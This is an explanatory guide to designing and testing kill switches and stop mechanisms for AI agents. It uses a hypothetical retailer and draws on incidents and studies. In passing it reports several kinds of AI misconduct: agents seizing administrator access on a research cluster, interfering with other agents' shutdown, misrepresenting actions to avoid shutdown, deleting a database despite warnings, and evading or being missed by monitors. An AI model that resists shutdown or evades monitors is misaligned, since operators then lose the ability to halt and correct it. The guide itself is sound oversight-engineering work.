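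### How often anyone stops a harmful AI

Perez also tried to measure how often stops happen. He had two language models from different laboratories independently classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, following a protocol he had fixed in advance. The analysis found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept.

Where a stop was possible but absent, the analysis also found that what was missing was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, such as the authority to halt the system, and mostly technical for physical harms and agentic systems. If that is right, a new law would do little for a company like Tarnside until the company has built a mechanism to carry out the stop.

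The 80% figure isn't the failure rate of stop mechanisms, because early stops that prevent any harm may never enter a collection of incidents. Some harms, like a single false answer, are also over at once and leave nothing to halt. If a report doesn't mention a stop that took place, the models can't count it. Judging whether a stop would have been possible is also harder than recording what happened, because it means imagining a different course of events.

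Using two models catches some mistakes, but how many depends on whether they make the same ones. Suppose each wrongly classifies 10% of incidents. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same incident in

$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$$

of cases. If both learned from similar text and share the same blind spots, it could be as many as 10%, and their agreement would reveal none of these errors.

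Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding duties to stop. None fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when to restart.

Companies haven't filled the gap by themselves. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, 79% of whom had no tested way to shut down a running agent in real time. The survey was done by Kiteworks, which sells security products and so has an interest in the result, but half that share would still be large.

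### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the July incident, OpenAI changed its procedure. Automated monitors read the models' written reasoning and actions. When they detect something worrying, the goal is to alert staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that responders "are expected to pause the relevant activity" unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

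Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the two periods separately, but together they mean that an activity could continue for an hour after the monitors detect it. In July, the agents posted more than 500 messages on their message board in an hour.

CyberScoop reported that unresolved problems would "automatically pause the work", but according to OpenAI's own documents, the work pauses only if someone answers the page. OpenAI's technical report mentions work on a system that would end an evaluation if staff don't respond within a short period. OpenAI eventually aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Both were plans in August 2026.

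The most useful part of the rule is that responders must show that an alert is false if they want a run to continue. The staff who let the run continue on June 27 couldn't have done so, because the alert was true. The July 19 alert would have led to a pause within half an hour instead of after five and a half hours. Both conclusions assume that the alerts would have counted as severe, and OpenAI was still working out the severity levels when it published the rule.

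There is a simple reason to pause when in doubt. Let $p$ be the chance that the alert is genuine, $h$ the harm per hour if it is genuine and the activity continues, and $c$ the cost per hour of pausing. Pausing is worthwhile when

$$p \times h > c.$$

Suppose that halting all of Tarnside's agents costs £2,000 an hour in lost service. If the alert concerns the refund agent at its busiest, six refunds a minute of up to £50 each could cost £18,000 an hour. Tarnside should then pause if the chance of a real problem is above

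$$\frac{2{,}000}{18{,}000} \approx 11\%.$$

By the same reasoning, OpenAI's rule may be too lenient for tests. Pausing an evaluation does little harm, so it seems better to pause immediately and then use the 30 minutes to investigate. Letting a system run during a short investigation is easier to defend when customers use it all day.

Full automation removes the delay but makes false alarms more expensive. Two false alarms a week, each halting Tarnside for half an hour, would cost £2,000 a week. Monitors also miss attacks. In a test reported by Axios, Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past its monitoring ten times each. The monitoring missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight of them every time. An automatic stop can therefore supplement the staff who watch the system but can't replace them. Tarnside could let a program trigger narrow stops, such as blocking refunds,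 and leave the global stop to people unless nobody answers.

### The order of a global stop

Suppose someone at Tarnside triggers a global stop at 15:58. The supplier payments are due to go out at 16:00, so the order of the steps matters.

| Step | Time | What happens | Why it comes here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Block new work | 15:58:02 | No new missions, sub-agents, queued jobs or automatic restarts | Otherwise agents create work faster than the stop can remove it |
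| 2. Freeze releases and payments | 15:58:05 | The payment queue and the release pipeline hold everything | These effects are the hardest to undo, and some run on a timetable |
| 3. Cut tools and communication | 15:58:10 | The gateways refuse the agents' calls and messages, and the firewall blocks the model provider | After this, the agents' decisions have no further effect through these routes |
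| 4. End the agents | 15:58:15–16:01 | Their processes end and their credentials become invalid | It takes longest, and ending an agent leaves its queued jobs in place |
| 5. Verify | From 16:01 | Separate software and staff look for anything still running | A check made earlier could miss work that was about to start |

If Tarnside had begun by ending the agents, it would still have been doing so at 16:00, and the payments would have gone out.

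The first three steps only change settings at enforcement points, so one program can send all the changes within seconds. It shouldn't wait for each step to succeed, because one broken connection would then hold up the rest of the stop. If the release pipeline doesn't respond, for example, the program should report this, move on to the tools and keep retrying the pipeline.

In the last step, the controller waits until every harness, queue and gateway has accounted for its outstanding work, as in a mission stop. Staff then compare the result with records from outside the system, such as the bank's list of payments. Gulf News warns that "a quiet dashboard" can suggest the problem is over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

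### What stays on

Logging, monitoring and the program that carries out the stop keep running. Staff keep their own access to the bank, the cloud account and the customer records. The web shop stays open because it is ordinary software, though customers may have to wait for answers.

Stopping an agent is hardest when its task is dangerous to abandon. Suppose the maintenance agent is moving the customer database to a new server and half the orders are already there. Stopping the agent then could leave new orders on one server and their payments on the other. Ordinary software should be ready to finish the move or reverse it. The agent should keep running only if nothing else can do the job, with access to only those two servers and a fixed time limit.

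Tarnside has to list these tasks before an emergency and name a replacement for each one. Agents must not be able to add to the list, because an agent could then avoid the stop by describing its work as critical. The Kill Switch Act would similarly require officials to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

### A trigger outside the system

The trigger must work even when everything it stops has failed or is under someone else's control. On July 19, OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster (a group of connected computers). If the cluster's trigger had run on the cluster itself, the agents could have disabled it.

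It is easy to overlook parts that the stop mechanism shares with the agents. Tarnside's stop page might run on the same rented server as the agents, or staff might log in to it through the same credential service. Staff might also receive the warning by e-mail, through the mail gateway that a faulty agent has just overloaded. The trigger therefore needs a separate server and login, and staff need a second way to receive alerts, such as a phone call. They should also keep the phone numbers of the bank and the cloud provider on paper.

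The evidence for stopping a system can also depend on that system. OpenAI's monitors read what the models write while they reason, and Fortune notes research showing that this text doesn't always reflect a model's real goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the company designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in it. Tarnside can add signals that its agents don't write, such as the number of refunds the bank has received in the past minute. The monitor should also run on a different model from the agents, because a planted instruction that misleads the agents might also mislead a monitor that shares their model.

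### Permissions that run out

A stop signal can't reach an agent through a broken connection. One way around this is to make agents stop unless their permission to act is renewed. Each agent receives a short-lived permission, and the payment gateway and other enforcement points refuse its actions once the permission expires. A renewal service extends the permission only if no active stop covers the agent.

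Suppose permissions last 60 seconds and each harness renews its agent's permission every 20 seconds. The refund agent's permission is renewed at 15:39:45. At 15:40:00 its server loses the connection to the renewal service but can still reach the payment gateway. At 15:40:10 the head of support tries to stop the agent, but the signal doesn't arrive. At 15:40:45 the permission expires and the gateway refuses the next refund. In the worst case, when the connection breaks just after a renewal, the agent can send six refunds, worth up to £300, in the 60 seconds before its permission expires.

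The gateway has to measure time with its own clock, since the clock on the agent's server could be wrong. Queued payments need a valid permission when they go out.

The drawback is that if the renewal service fails, all ten agents stop within a minute, including those that were working properly. A 20-minute failure would leave them idle for about 19 minutes, which costs around £640 at £2,000 an hour. Longer permissions make these stoppages rarer but let an unreachable agent run for longer.

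| Length of permission | Most an unreachable agent could refund | Failure of the renewal service that never stops an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | £300 | Up to 40 seconds |
| 5 minutes | £1,500 | Up to 4 minutes 40 seconds |
| 30 minutes | £9,000 | Up to 29 minutes 40 seconds |

If the renewal service fails for 20 minutes once a month, 60-second permissions cost Tarnside £640 a month more than 30-minute ones. But they save up to £8,700 each time an unreachable agent is sending wrong refunds. If each incident would save the full £8,700, one incident a year is enough to cover the extra cost. The order-lookup agent can't send money, so it could have 30-minute permissions.

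A second renewal server would prevent most accidental stops, but both servers must then receive every stop command, or the agent can renew its permission at the one that didn't. Harnesses also need to distinguish a service that didn't respond from a refused renewal, because agents can resume after a failure once the service returns, but must wait for people to lift the stop after a refusal.

Expiry also doesn't detect bad behavior. An agent that sends wrong refunds over a working connection will keep getting its permission renewed until someone notices.

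In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a similar idea for hardware. AI chips would work only with a valid "operating license", according to Axios, so a developer that lost its license would also lose the computing power. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but they would need to become much harder to circumvent, and countries would have to agree to build them into all of the most advanced chips.

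### Who may stop and who may restart

Giving one person the power to stop everything is fast, but that person can make a mistake, and an attacker can impersonate them. A second approval reduces both risks and takes time. Suppose it takes ten minutes to reach the second person. In a real emergency at six wrong refunds a minute, the delay could cost

$$10 \times 6 \times 50 = £3{,}000.$$

A mistaken stop that lasts half an hour costs £1,000. If one stop in ten is a mistake, then over ten stops the two-person rule saves at most £1,000 and could cost £27,000 by delaying the nine correct stops.

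The second person may also be unavailable. If three people hold the authority and each answers within five minutes 90% of the time, a two-person rule would fail in about 1 in 36 emergencies, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a one-person rule.

For Tarnside, one person should be enough. The answer would be different for a hospital or a power station, where a mistaken stop can injure people. Such an organization might give one person only the narrow stops, or keep a second approver on duty at all times.

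An attacker might impersonate an authorized person to trigger a stop, for example to switch off the agents that look for fraud. The stop button should therefore require a secure login, because a message or a familiar display name doesn't prove who someone is. When someone presses the button, the system should immediately identify them to the other authorized people, one of whom should review the decision while the stop remains active.

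Giving people the authority to stop a system doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Perez describes an accident at a Massachusetts station in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Anyone could have pressed the marked stop button, but people walked past for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. Tarnside should therefore always have one named person on duty whose job includes pressing the button, and should promise not to punish an honest mistake.

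Restarting is different because waiting usually costs less than restarting too early. If the refund agent still has its fault, each minute it runs could cost £300, compared with about £33 for each minute it stays stopped. A second approval is then worth a ten-minute wait. If each approver would wrongly approve a restart 5% of the time, two independent approvers would both be wrong only 0.25% of the time. They should look at different evidence, or they may make the same mistake. At Tarnside, an engineer could confirm that the cause is repaired, and an accounts clerk could check the unfinished payments against the bank's records.

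OpenAI's July 7 restart left the agents a way to communicate. The company has since announced clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Gulf News recommends deciding both before an incident. Neither approver should be an agent, and no agent should be able to gather the two approvals for them.

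## Which stops to build first and which can wait

A company's first agents will probably be ready before all seven stops are. Tarnside could hold the agents back until every stop works, or start them with few powers and add stops as those powers grow. Some published advice supports each option.

### Gradual adoption

In guidance published on May 1, 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies recommend phased deployment, in which agents start with restricted interfaces or in a sandbox and gain access and autonomy step by step. The deploying organization keeps evaluating the agents and uses the results to decide whether to expand or reduce their access. The agencies also advise organizations to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never unrestricted access.

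The guidance has no section on shutdown. It mentions the subject only in a warning that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid it. Its advice on stopping is spread over several lists:

- People should be able to interrupt a task while it runs.
- An agent should stop by default when a situation is uncertain, and refer it to a person.
- Software should automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.
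- Rate limits should interrupt long-running tasks.
- A rollback should return the system to a version that is known to work.

These measures cover parts of several stops, but the agencies don't say which must work before the first agent starts. An appendix of prerequisites comes closest, listing credentials that expire when a job is complete and an incident response plan that the organization regularly tests. A company could meet the second requirement by talking through an emergency in a meeting, without ever stopping a running agent.

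Other official advice is more direct. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, part of an Australian government standard, calls for kill switches to halt agents quickly and rollback to restore the last safe state just as fast. The UK's NCSC, one of the six agencies, wants organizations to decide, before deployment, who can stop the system. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC considers an agent "not ready for deployment" if nobody can contain its actions.

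### The stand-down drill

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* (November 2026) argues that an organization should give agents no access to its systems until it is sure they will obey an order to stop. The organization would prove this with a stand-down drill, in which it tells the agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer reach any system and are no longer doing anything.

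The agents must be working as a team during the drill, because tests of single agents can miss what several can do together, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. In a study of 17 models, one agent interfered with another's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent test runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs, according to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*. These were controlled experiments, so the rates may not apply to real workplaces.

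In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a similar drill for internet providers but is less strict about when it must happen. An agent may do limited work before the drill, such as summarizing outages, but must pass it before changing live systems. If the stop fails, the company repairs it before giving the agents more permissions.

Both articles are opinion pieces, but some official bodies now hold similar views. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, reports that the institute will run no more such tests without live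 monitoring and the ability to switch the agent off. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that three US agencies recommend testing controls before relying on them. Their advice is for organizations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, so it doesn't cover most companies that only use agents.

### Where the two approaches part

Under both approaches, agents would have to earn their access, and people would use evidence the agents can't alter to check their actions. But the six agencies would let an agent begin with a harmless task while the organization learns how it behaves, whereas Homeland Security Newswire would keep it out of every system until the drill succeeds.

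With gradual adoption and no drill, the company may not find out that a stop doesn't work until it needs it. But a strict ban on access before the drill is hard to apply, because if the agents can't reach anything, there is nothing for the drill to stop. The drill needs substitutes for the real tools, such as a test bank that records payments without making them. Passing the drill also proves little about powers the agents didn't have at the time. If three drafting agents stop correctly, Tarnside still doesn't know whether ten agents with access to the bank would.

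It therefore seems best to increase the agents' powers gradually and to hold a drill before the first run and before each increase.

### A test for postponing a stop

Neither approach says which of the seven stops may wait. The following test is this reference's own reasoning, and no agency has endorsed it. A stop may wait if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. **The power is off.** No agent has the credentials or connections it would need to do what the stop is meant to prevent.
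2. **A broader stop is good enough.** A working stop covers the same actions, takes effect soon enough and costs a bearable amount to use.

In either case, staff must be able to see that the stop is missing.

An instruction to an agent doesn't meet the first condition. Replit's agent could still delete the database despite eleven written warnings. At Tarnside, the agents' power to make payments is off if no agent has a credential that the payment gateway accepts, no agent can log in to the bank's website, and a test payment fails.

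The second condition depends on people as well as software. Suppose $h$ is the most harm the agents can do per minute, $t_d$ is the time people take to decide, $t_e$ is the time the broader stop takes to work, and $H$ is the largest loss the company can accept. The broader stop is fast enough only if

$$h \times (t_d + t_e) \le H.$$

A global stop might block refunds within 10 seconds. But if the manager on duty takes 20 minutes to decide whether a few odd refunds justify halting all ten agents, the refund agent can send 120 more refunds, worth up to £6,000. The manager would probably act much sooner if they could stop only the refund agent.

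Tarnside can build the first condition into its software by having the credential service issue no payment credentials until the payment stop has passed its drill. Nobody could then enable payments early because of a deadline or because they forgot that the stop was missing.

A decision to postpone building a stop should also have an end date, even if the system's powers don't change. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents* similarly recommends that an agent go back to needing approval unless the person responsible renews its autonomy.

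### Three stages at Tarnside

Suppose Tarnside introduces its agents in three stages:

1. **Drafting only.** The agents read orders, invoices and code, and write drafts. People send every e-mail, make every payment and release every change.
2. **Sending and paying within limits.** The reply agent sends e-mails, the refund agent pays up to £50 per refund, and the payment agent pays approved suppliers up to £500 per invoice.
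3. **Releasing software unattended.** The patch agent releases changes to the web shop at night, with nobody approving them.

Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* makes the same distinction between the first two stages, noting that drafting a supplier e-mail carries different risks from sending it. The third stage goes beyond what the six agencies recommend, because they want a person to approve high-impact actions first. The table shows what Tarnside would need if it went ahead with the third stage anyway.

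| Stop | 1. Drafting only | 2. Sending and paying within limits | 3. Releasing software unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (global) | Needed: no broader stop exists | Needed, and must now hold queued payments | Needed, and must now hold releases |
| One agent | Needed: the global stop uses the same parts | Needed: one agent can send wrong refunds | Needed: the patch agent works while staff sleep |
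| Spending: computing | Needed: every model call costs money | Needed | Needed, with a limit for each night |
| Spending: purchases and payments | Can wait: no agent can pay | Needed before the first payment | Needed |
| One tool | Can wait: agents can only read, and a global stop costs little | Needed for e-mail and payment | Needed for the code tool too |
| One mission | Can wait: nothing in a queue takes effect without a person | Usually needed: queued payments outlast the agents | Needed: so do queued releases |
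| Communication | Can wait: agents can't contact outsiders, and the global stop covers messages between agents | Needed: agents write to customers and suppliers | Needed |
| Deployment | Can wait: staff make every release | Can wait: staff still make every release, and the agent stop covers a faulty agent version | Needed before the first unattended release |

Three controls are necessary from the first run. One is the global stop, because there is no broader stop to fall back on if it fails, and the power it governs is active whenever any agent is running.

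An agent stop is worth building early, even while a global stop would disrupt little work. A proper global stop already has to end each agent, revoke its identity and prevent its restart, so an agent stop needs little more than an extra button. It would also be difficult to give ten agents separate identities later if they had always shared one.

Computing costs begin with the first model call, even if the agents only write drafts. The global stop covers those calls, but somebody has to notice the problem and use it. If an agent gets stuck in a loop that costs £2 a minute at 18:00 and staff return at 08:00, Tarnside loses

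$$14 \times 60 \times 2 = £1{,}680.$$

An automatic limit in the harness would end the loop after a few pounds of spending. A provider's budget alert could arrive hours late, and that delay is the metering delay in the overspend formula.

A purchase stop can wait until agents can buy, because blocking an impossible action adds no protection. The same goes for a release stop. This reasoning holds only if agents have no way to take the action. A drafting agent with open internet access could fill in an order form on a supplier's website, so at this stage Tarnside should choose one of the stricter network levels in the NCSC's advice.

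Whether to build the mission stop is the hardest decision in the second stage. Without it, if invoices go wrong, staff could hold all payments and stop the three invoice agents one by one. But holding all payments would also halt refunds, and staff might miss a sub-agent. This may be bearable if Tarnside has a few invoice problems a year.

### The cost of relying on a broader stop

A company can estimate what it loses by using a broad stop where a narrow one would do. Suppose a US retailer has six incidents a year, each of which halts healthy work for four hours, and that work is worth $2,000 an hour. The cost is

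$$6 \times 4 \times 2{,}000 = \$48{,}000 \text{ a year}.$$

The retailer should compare this loss with the cost of a narrower stop. Suppose a mission stop costs $60,000 to build, lasts three years and takes $15,000 a year to test and maintain, or $35,000 a year in total. If it halts a tenth as much healthy work, it saves 90% of $48,000, or $43,200 a year, so it is worth building.

The result depends heavily on the number of incidents. With two a year, the stop would save only $14,400 and the retailer would do better to wait. The break-even point is

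$$\frac{35{,}000}{4 \times 2{,}000 \times 0.9} \approx 4.9 \text{ incidents a year}.$$

A narrower stop may also cost less. IT Brew reports that Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert suggests listing all agents and dividing them into small groups, each with an identity that existing cloud controls can restrict or revoke. Each group could serve one mission.

For a new system, it seems better to build the broad stop first, because the company needs it to fall back on if a narrow stop fails or nobody knows which one to use. Smith (2026), in *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, would give up on the broad stop, calling the kill switch "dead" and favoring containment.

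The calculation shouldn't decide cases of severe or irreversible harm. It counts only the healthy work that a stop interrupts and leaves out whatever the faulty agent does before somebody presses the button. Suppose one of Tarnside's agents could change the fitting instructions for bicycle brakes. If it published a wrong instruction, a customer could be seriously injured within hours. Tarnside could multiply the cost of an injury by its probability and add the result, but this has three problems:

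- The company has no good data on such a rare event, so a small change in the guess could reverse the result.
- The company would save the money, while the customer would suffer the injury.
- A yearly average treats the loss as something the company can make up later. Nobody can do that for a death, and a leak of every customer's address would be just as permanent.

Regardless of the calculation, Tarnside should keep powers like these off until it has built a fast, narrow stop for them. It could also make the harm reversible. If brake instructions went live only after a mechanic had checked them, a slower stop would be enough.

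### A drill with pass conditions

Before the second stage, Tarnside could run a drill on a copy of its system, with a test bank and a test mail server that replace the real ones and record everything they receive. All ten agents would work on realistic tasks. As in Tsipursky's design, the drill would include an unsent message to a supplier and a queued change to an account, and an authorized employee would withdraw permission halfway through. Tarnside would add a sub-agent that is just starting, a payment due at 16:00 and a follow-up e-mail scheduled for the next morning.

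If the real agents happen to obey the order, the drill will show little about enforcement. In some runs, Tarnside should therefore replace one agent's model with a simple program that keeps requesting test payments whatever it is told.

| What to measure | How to measure it | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Time to last effect | From pressing the button to the last payment, e-mail or change that the test services record | At most 10 seconds in every run |
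| Effects after the stop | Anything the test services record after those 10 seconds | None, including the 16:00 payment and the next morning's e-mail |
| Surviving sub-agents | A separate program looks for running processes, unfinished tasks and credentials that still work | None |
| Safe restart | Staff repair a planted fault, approve the restart and watch the first hour | No old job resumes, no payment repeats, and other active stops stay in place |

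The ten-second figure was chosen for Tarnside's refunds. Eurasia Review argues that no single number proves that a system is under control, because the time available to review an office document is very different from the time available to stop an industrial machine.

The article also warns against relying on the average stop time. Suppose 19 runs stop in 2 seconds each and one takes 90. The average is 6.4 seconds, which looks like a pass, but in the slow run the refund agent could have sent nine refunds, worth up to £450. Tarnside should count the drill as failed and find out what happened. It should do the same if part of the log is missing, because it then can't confirm that the stop worked.

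Staff have to keep watching for longer than the longest timer in the system. If they stop after ten minutes, they will miss an e-mail scheduled for the next morning. They can avoid the wait by moving the test system's clock forward.

The three US agencies advise operators to check, before restarting agents, that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work, according to The Vanguard USA. A drill is also a good time for staff to practice working without the agents, for example by paying urgent refunds by hand. A manager who has seen this work will be less reluctant to stop the agents.

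A few successful runs are weak evidence that a stop is reliable. If a stop fails with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Even with a failure rate of 14%, 20 runs would all succeed about 5% of the time. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%, Tarnside needs 59 successes in a row, and for 1% it needs 299. Software can run hundreds of drills overnight on the test system, but drills that test people's decisions will be much rarer, perhaps one each quarter.

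Operators should repeat a stop drill, even after passing it, before giving agents a new model, tool, permission or way of delegating work, because any of these can change the result.

### Too many switches

Adding more stops can cause problems. By the third stage, Tarnside would have 22 controls: ten for agents, three for missions, three for tools, two each for spending and deployment, and one each for communication and the whole system. If each has a 0.1% chance per day of wrongly blocking something, Tarnside can expect about eight false stops a year. People can also choose the wrong control under stress. At Knight Capital, an attempted repair during the emergency made the losses worse.

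The six agencies' guidance gives reasons both for and against adding more stops. It warns that tightly connected components can fail because of small, unnoticed incompatibilities. Each stop adds another component. But the guidance also recommends overlapping layers of security so that one failure doesn't leave the system unprotected.

One way to make it easier to choose which stops to use is to give staff a few presets, each of which triggers a fixed group of stops. The person on duty then only has to recognize what is going wrong and doesn't need to know the cause.

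| Preset | When to press it | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Payments, refunds or bills look wrong | Holds the payment queue, blocks payments and refunds, lowers the computing limit |
| Messages | Customers or suppliers receive something they shouldn't | Blocks every route for external e-mail and all messages between agents |
| Changes | The shop, a price or an agent's settings change unexpectedly | Freezes releases, prompts and settings, stops the maintenance agents |
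| Everything | None of the others fits, or the person isn't sure | The global stop |

Specialists can still use the 22 individual controls. Once they find the cause, they must activate the right narrow stop before lifting the preset, or the faulty agent will be free to act until the narrow stop takes effect.

The US Army wants a similar mix for a pilot project in which AI agents would defend its networks. According to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026), the project's requirements include a master kill switch and an undo function for actions such as changing firewalls and patching software.

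Presets make choosing easier, but they don't make the controls behind them more reliable. If a preset needs six controls and each works 99% of the time, all six will work together only about

$$0.99^6 \approx 94\%$$

of the time, assuming that they fail independently. The drills should therefore use the same buttons that staff would press in an emergency. Presets can also become outdated. If Tarnside adds a second payment service and nobody adds it to "Money", pressing that button will leave the new service running. Every new tool should belong to all four presets until somebody has decided where it fits.

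## Reporting truthfully on stops that do not exist

A manager who presses the "Money" preset has no time to check whether the controls behind it exist, so someone must have recorded this correctly beforehand. A false entry can do more harm than an empty one, because a manager who knows that a stop is missing can immediately use a broader one. Two accident investigations, one in aviation and one in nuclear power, show how such false entries arise.

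### An alert that most aircraft lacked

The Boeing 737 MAX has sensors on both sides that measure its angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. These sensors sometimes fail, so Boeing included, as a standard feature, an alert that was supposed to light up when the two sides differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. According to the *Final Boeing 737 MAX Report* by the House Transportation Committee's majority staff, the alert didn't work on more than 80% of the aircraft, because the software displayed it only if the airline had also bought an optional dial.

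A repair caused the fault. In November 2014 Boeing told its software supplier that the alert should not depend on the dial, and the supplier's next versions followed that instruction. In May 2015 Boeing reported that the alert could appear when the sensor data was invalid, and the supplier fixed this by making the software check for the dial first. Boeing tested the change, found that the reported problem was gone and closed the case. The test result was correct, but it did not show that the alert still worked, and nobody at Boeing seems to have noticed that most aircraft had just lost it.

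Boeing learned that the alert was missing in August 2017, three months after airlines began carrying passengers on the MAX. An internal review concluded that this didn't affect safety, and Boeing put off the repair until 2020. In October 2017 an employee argued for a bulletin to tell pilots "what they may be missing". Boeing drafted a notice to the airlines but never sent it. In August 2018 it gave Lion Air a manual that still contained a picture of the working alert. A Lion Air MAX crashed ten weeks later, killing 189 people. By then, about 200 aircraft were flying without the alert.

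A working alert might not have saved that flight. Boeing and the US aviation regulator, the FAA, both maintained that the alert wasn't critical to safety, and investigators found far worse faults in the flight-control software. But the aircraft in both MAX crashes had faulty sensor data and no working alert. Indonesian investigators concluded that the lack of an alert left the Lion Air crew less aware of their situation. The House Transportation Committee adds that an alert on the aircraft's previous flight could have led mechanics to the bad sensor.

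The false manual also meant that a blank display could mislead pilots. They can reasonably conclude from a blank display that the sensors agree only if their aircraft has the alert, and the Lion Air pilots had no way to know whether theirs did.

### A lamp that showed only the command

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to let out pressure, as it should, but then failed to close. A control room lamp led the operators to believe it had closed. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the lamp showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed.

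Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators, worried that the system held too much water, cut the emergency supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and the reactor core suffered severe damage. They had other evidence of the leak, such as the heat in the pipe behind the valve. But that pipe had been too hot for weeks, so the heat no longer stood out.

The plant installed the lamp as a safety improvement after the same valve had stuck open a year earlier, according to the President's Commission. The lamp probably made the second accident harder to recognize, because without it the operators would have had to look for other signs.

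Each stop needs two separate entries in a report. Its implementation status records whether it exists and works, and its activation status records how far it has progressed once somebody triggers it. Both are needed because a report can mislead readers about either one. Boeing's manual was wrong about whether a control was present, and the lamp was misleading about whether a command had worked.

US nuclear rules now treat these as separate requirements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *References and Guidance* lists a requirement for "direct indication" of the position of relief and safety valves. NRC's *Task II.D* traces the demand for valve indication in the control room to the action plan that followed the Three Mile Island accident. Another rule on the list covers "bypass and inoperable status indication", which shows operators which safety systems are switched off or out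 of order. NRC's *Task I.D* says this could help prevent errors such as those caused by valves in the wrong position. On the day of the accident, valves in the emergency water supply were closed when they should have been open, perhaps because someone had left them that way after a test two days earlier.

### How existing formats mark a missing control

Security plans already have a vocabulary for absent controls. The US standards agency NIST publishes OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, a format for security plans that software can read. It has five standard values for whether a control is in place. They translate roughly as follows into the terms that Tarnside needs for its stops:

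| OSCAL value | What the organization is claiming | Status of the stop at Tarnside |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented | The control is fully in place | Operational if a current test proves it, otherwise built but untested |
| Partial | Some of it is in place | Degraded |
| Planned | There is a plan to build it | Not implemented |
| Alternative | Something else does the job | Not implemented, with the broader stop named |
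| Not applicable | The system doesn't need it | Not implemented, with proof that the agents lack the power concerned |

The status "planned" is useful to an auditor but dangerous for the person on duty, who may remember the plan and forget that nobody has carried it out. OSCAL also keeps test results in separate documents, so a reader who sees "implemented" in a plan can't tell from that whether anyone has tried the control.

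Machine builders face the same confusion with physical buttons. A portable control panel may have a red emergency stop button that does nothing once the panel is unplugged. The button still looks like a working one, so a worker who presses it in an emergency loses time. ISO 13850 therefore requires a measure to keep people from confusing active and inactive emergency stops. For example, the button can light up only when it is active, a cover can hide it when it is inactive, or workers can put the unplugged panel in proper storage.

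### "Available today" and "soon"

It can be unclear which features of a product for stopping AI agents already exist and which are only planned. The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an 'off switch' for misbehaving AI agents* reported that the US security company CrowdStrike introduced an "AI Kill Switch" on November 3, 2026. The switch is supposed to terminate a running agent, keep it from restarting and cut off its access to the company network.

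CrowdStrike announced that the switch "is available today" and that it stops an agent "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", which is the laptop or server on which the agent runs. A gateway can refuse the agent's calls to other systems, but the agent's program may keep running on the endpoint, where it could still change or delete local files. In the same announcement, CrowdStrike promised to terminate an agent "where it runs", but customers would have to wait for that part.

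That part matters a good deal by the company's own reasoning, since CrowdStrike (2026) called the endpoint "the control point for AI agent security" when it launched the surrounding product in September. The gateway was also new. SiliconANGLE reported that month that it was in pre-beta, an early test stage, with general release due the following quarter.

CrowdStrike disclosed the limit, but only in half a sentence. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* repeats the wording, and DQ Channels writes that endpoint termination is "planned next". Cybernews and The Indian Express reported that the switch was available immediately but left out the limit. The Indian Express also quoted the chief executive, George Kurtz, as saying that people building agents "never had the off button, and now they do". A manager who read only that coverage could easily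 believe that the switch covered their company's laptops.

A customer should list this product's gateway stop and endpoint stop separately. At launch, the endpoint stop would be "not implemented", and the gateway stop would be "built but untested" until the customer had tried it on its own agents. CrowdStrike's "soon" did not apply to blocking restarts or cutting network access, but the customer should test each of these separately.

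### What makers of agents disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents and agent platforms, using public information up to the end of 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four could act autonomously but had no documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and the automation platform n8n. Some business platforms offered only a way to stop all agents at once or to withdraw the whole deployment.

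The four may still have a stop. Staufer and colleagues didn't test any of the products. They wrote "None found" where they saw no public information about a feature, and "None" where they confirmed that it was absent. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 companies sent substantive comments. So "None found" may reflect a missing feature, poor documentation or a company's failure to reply.

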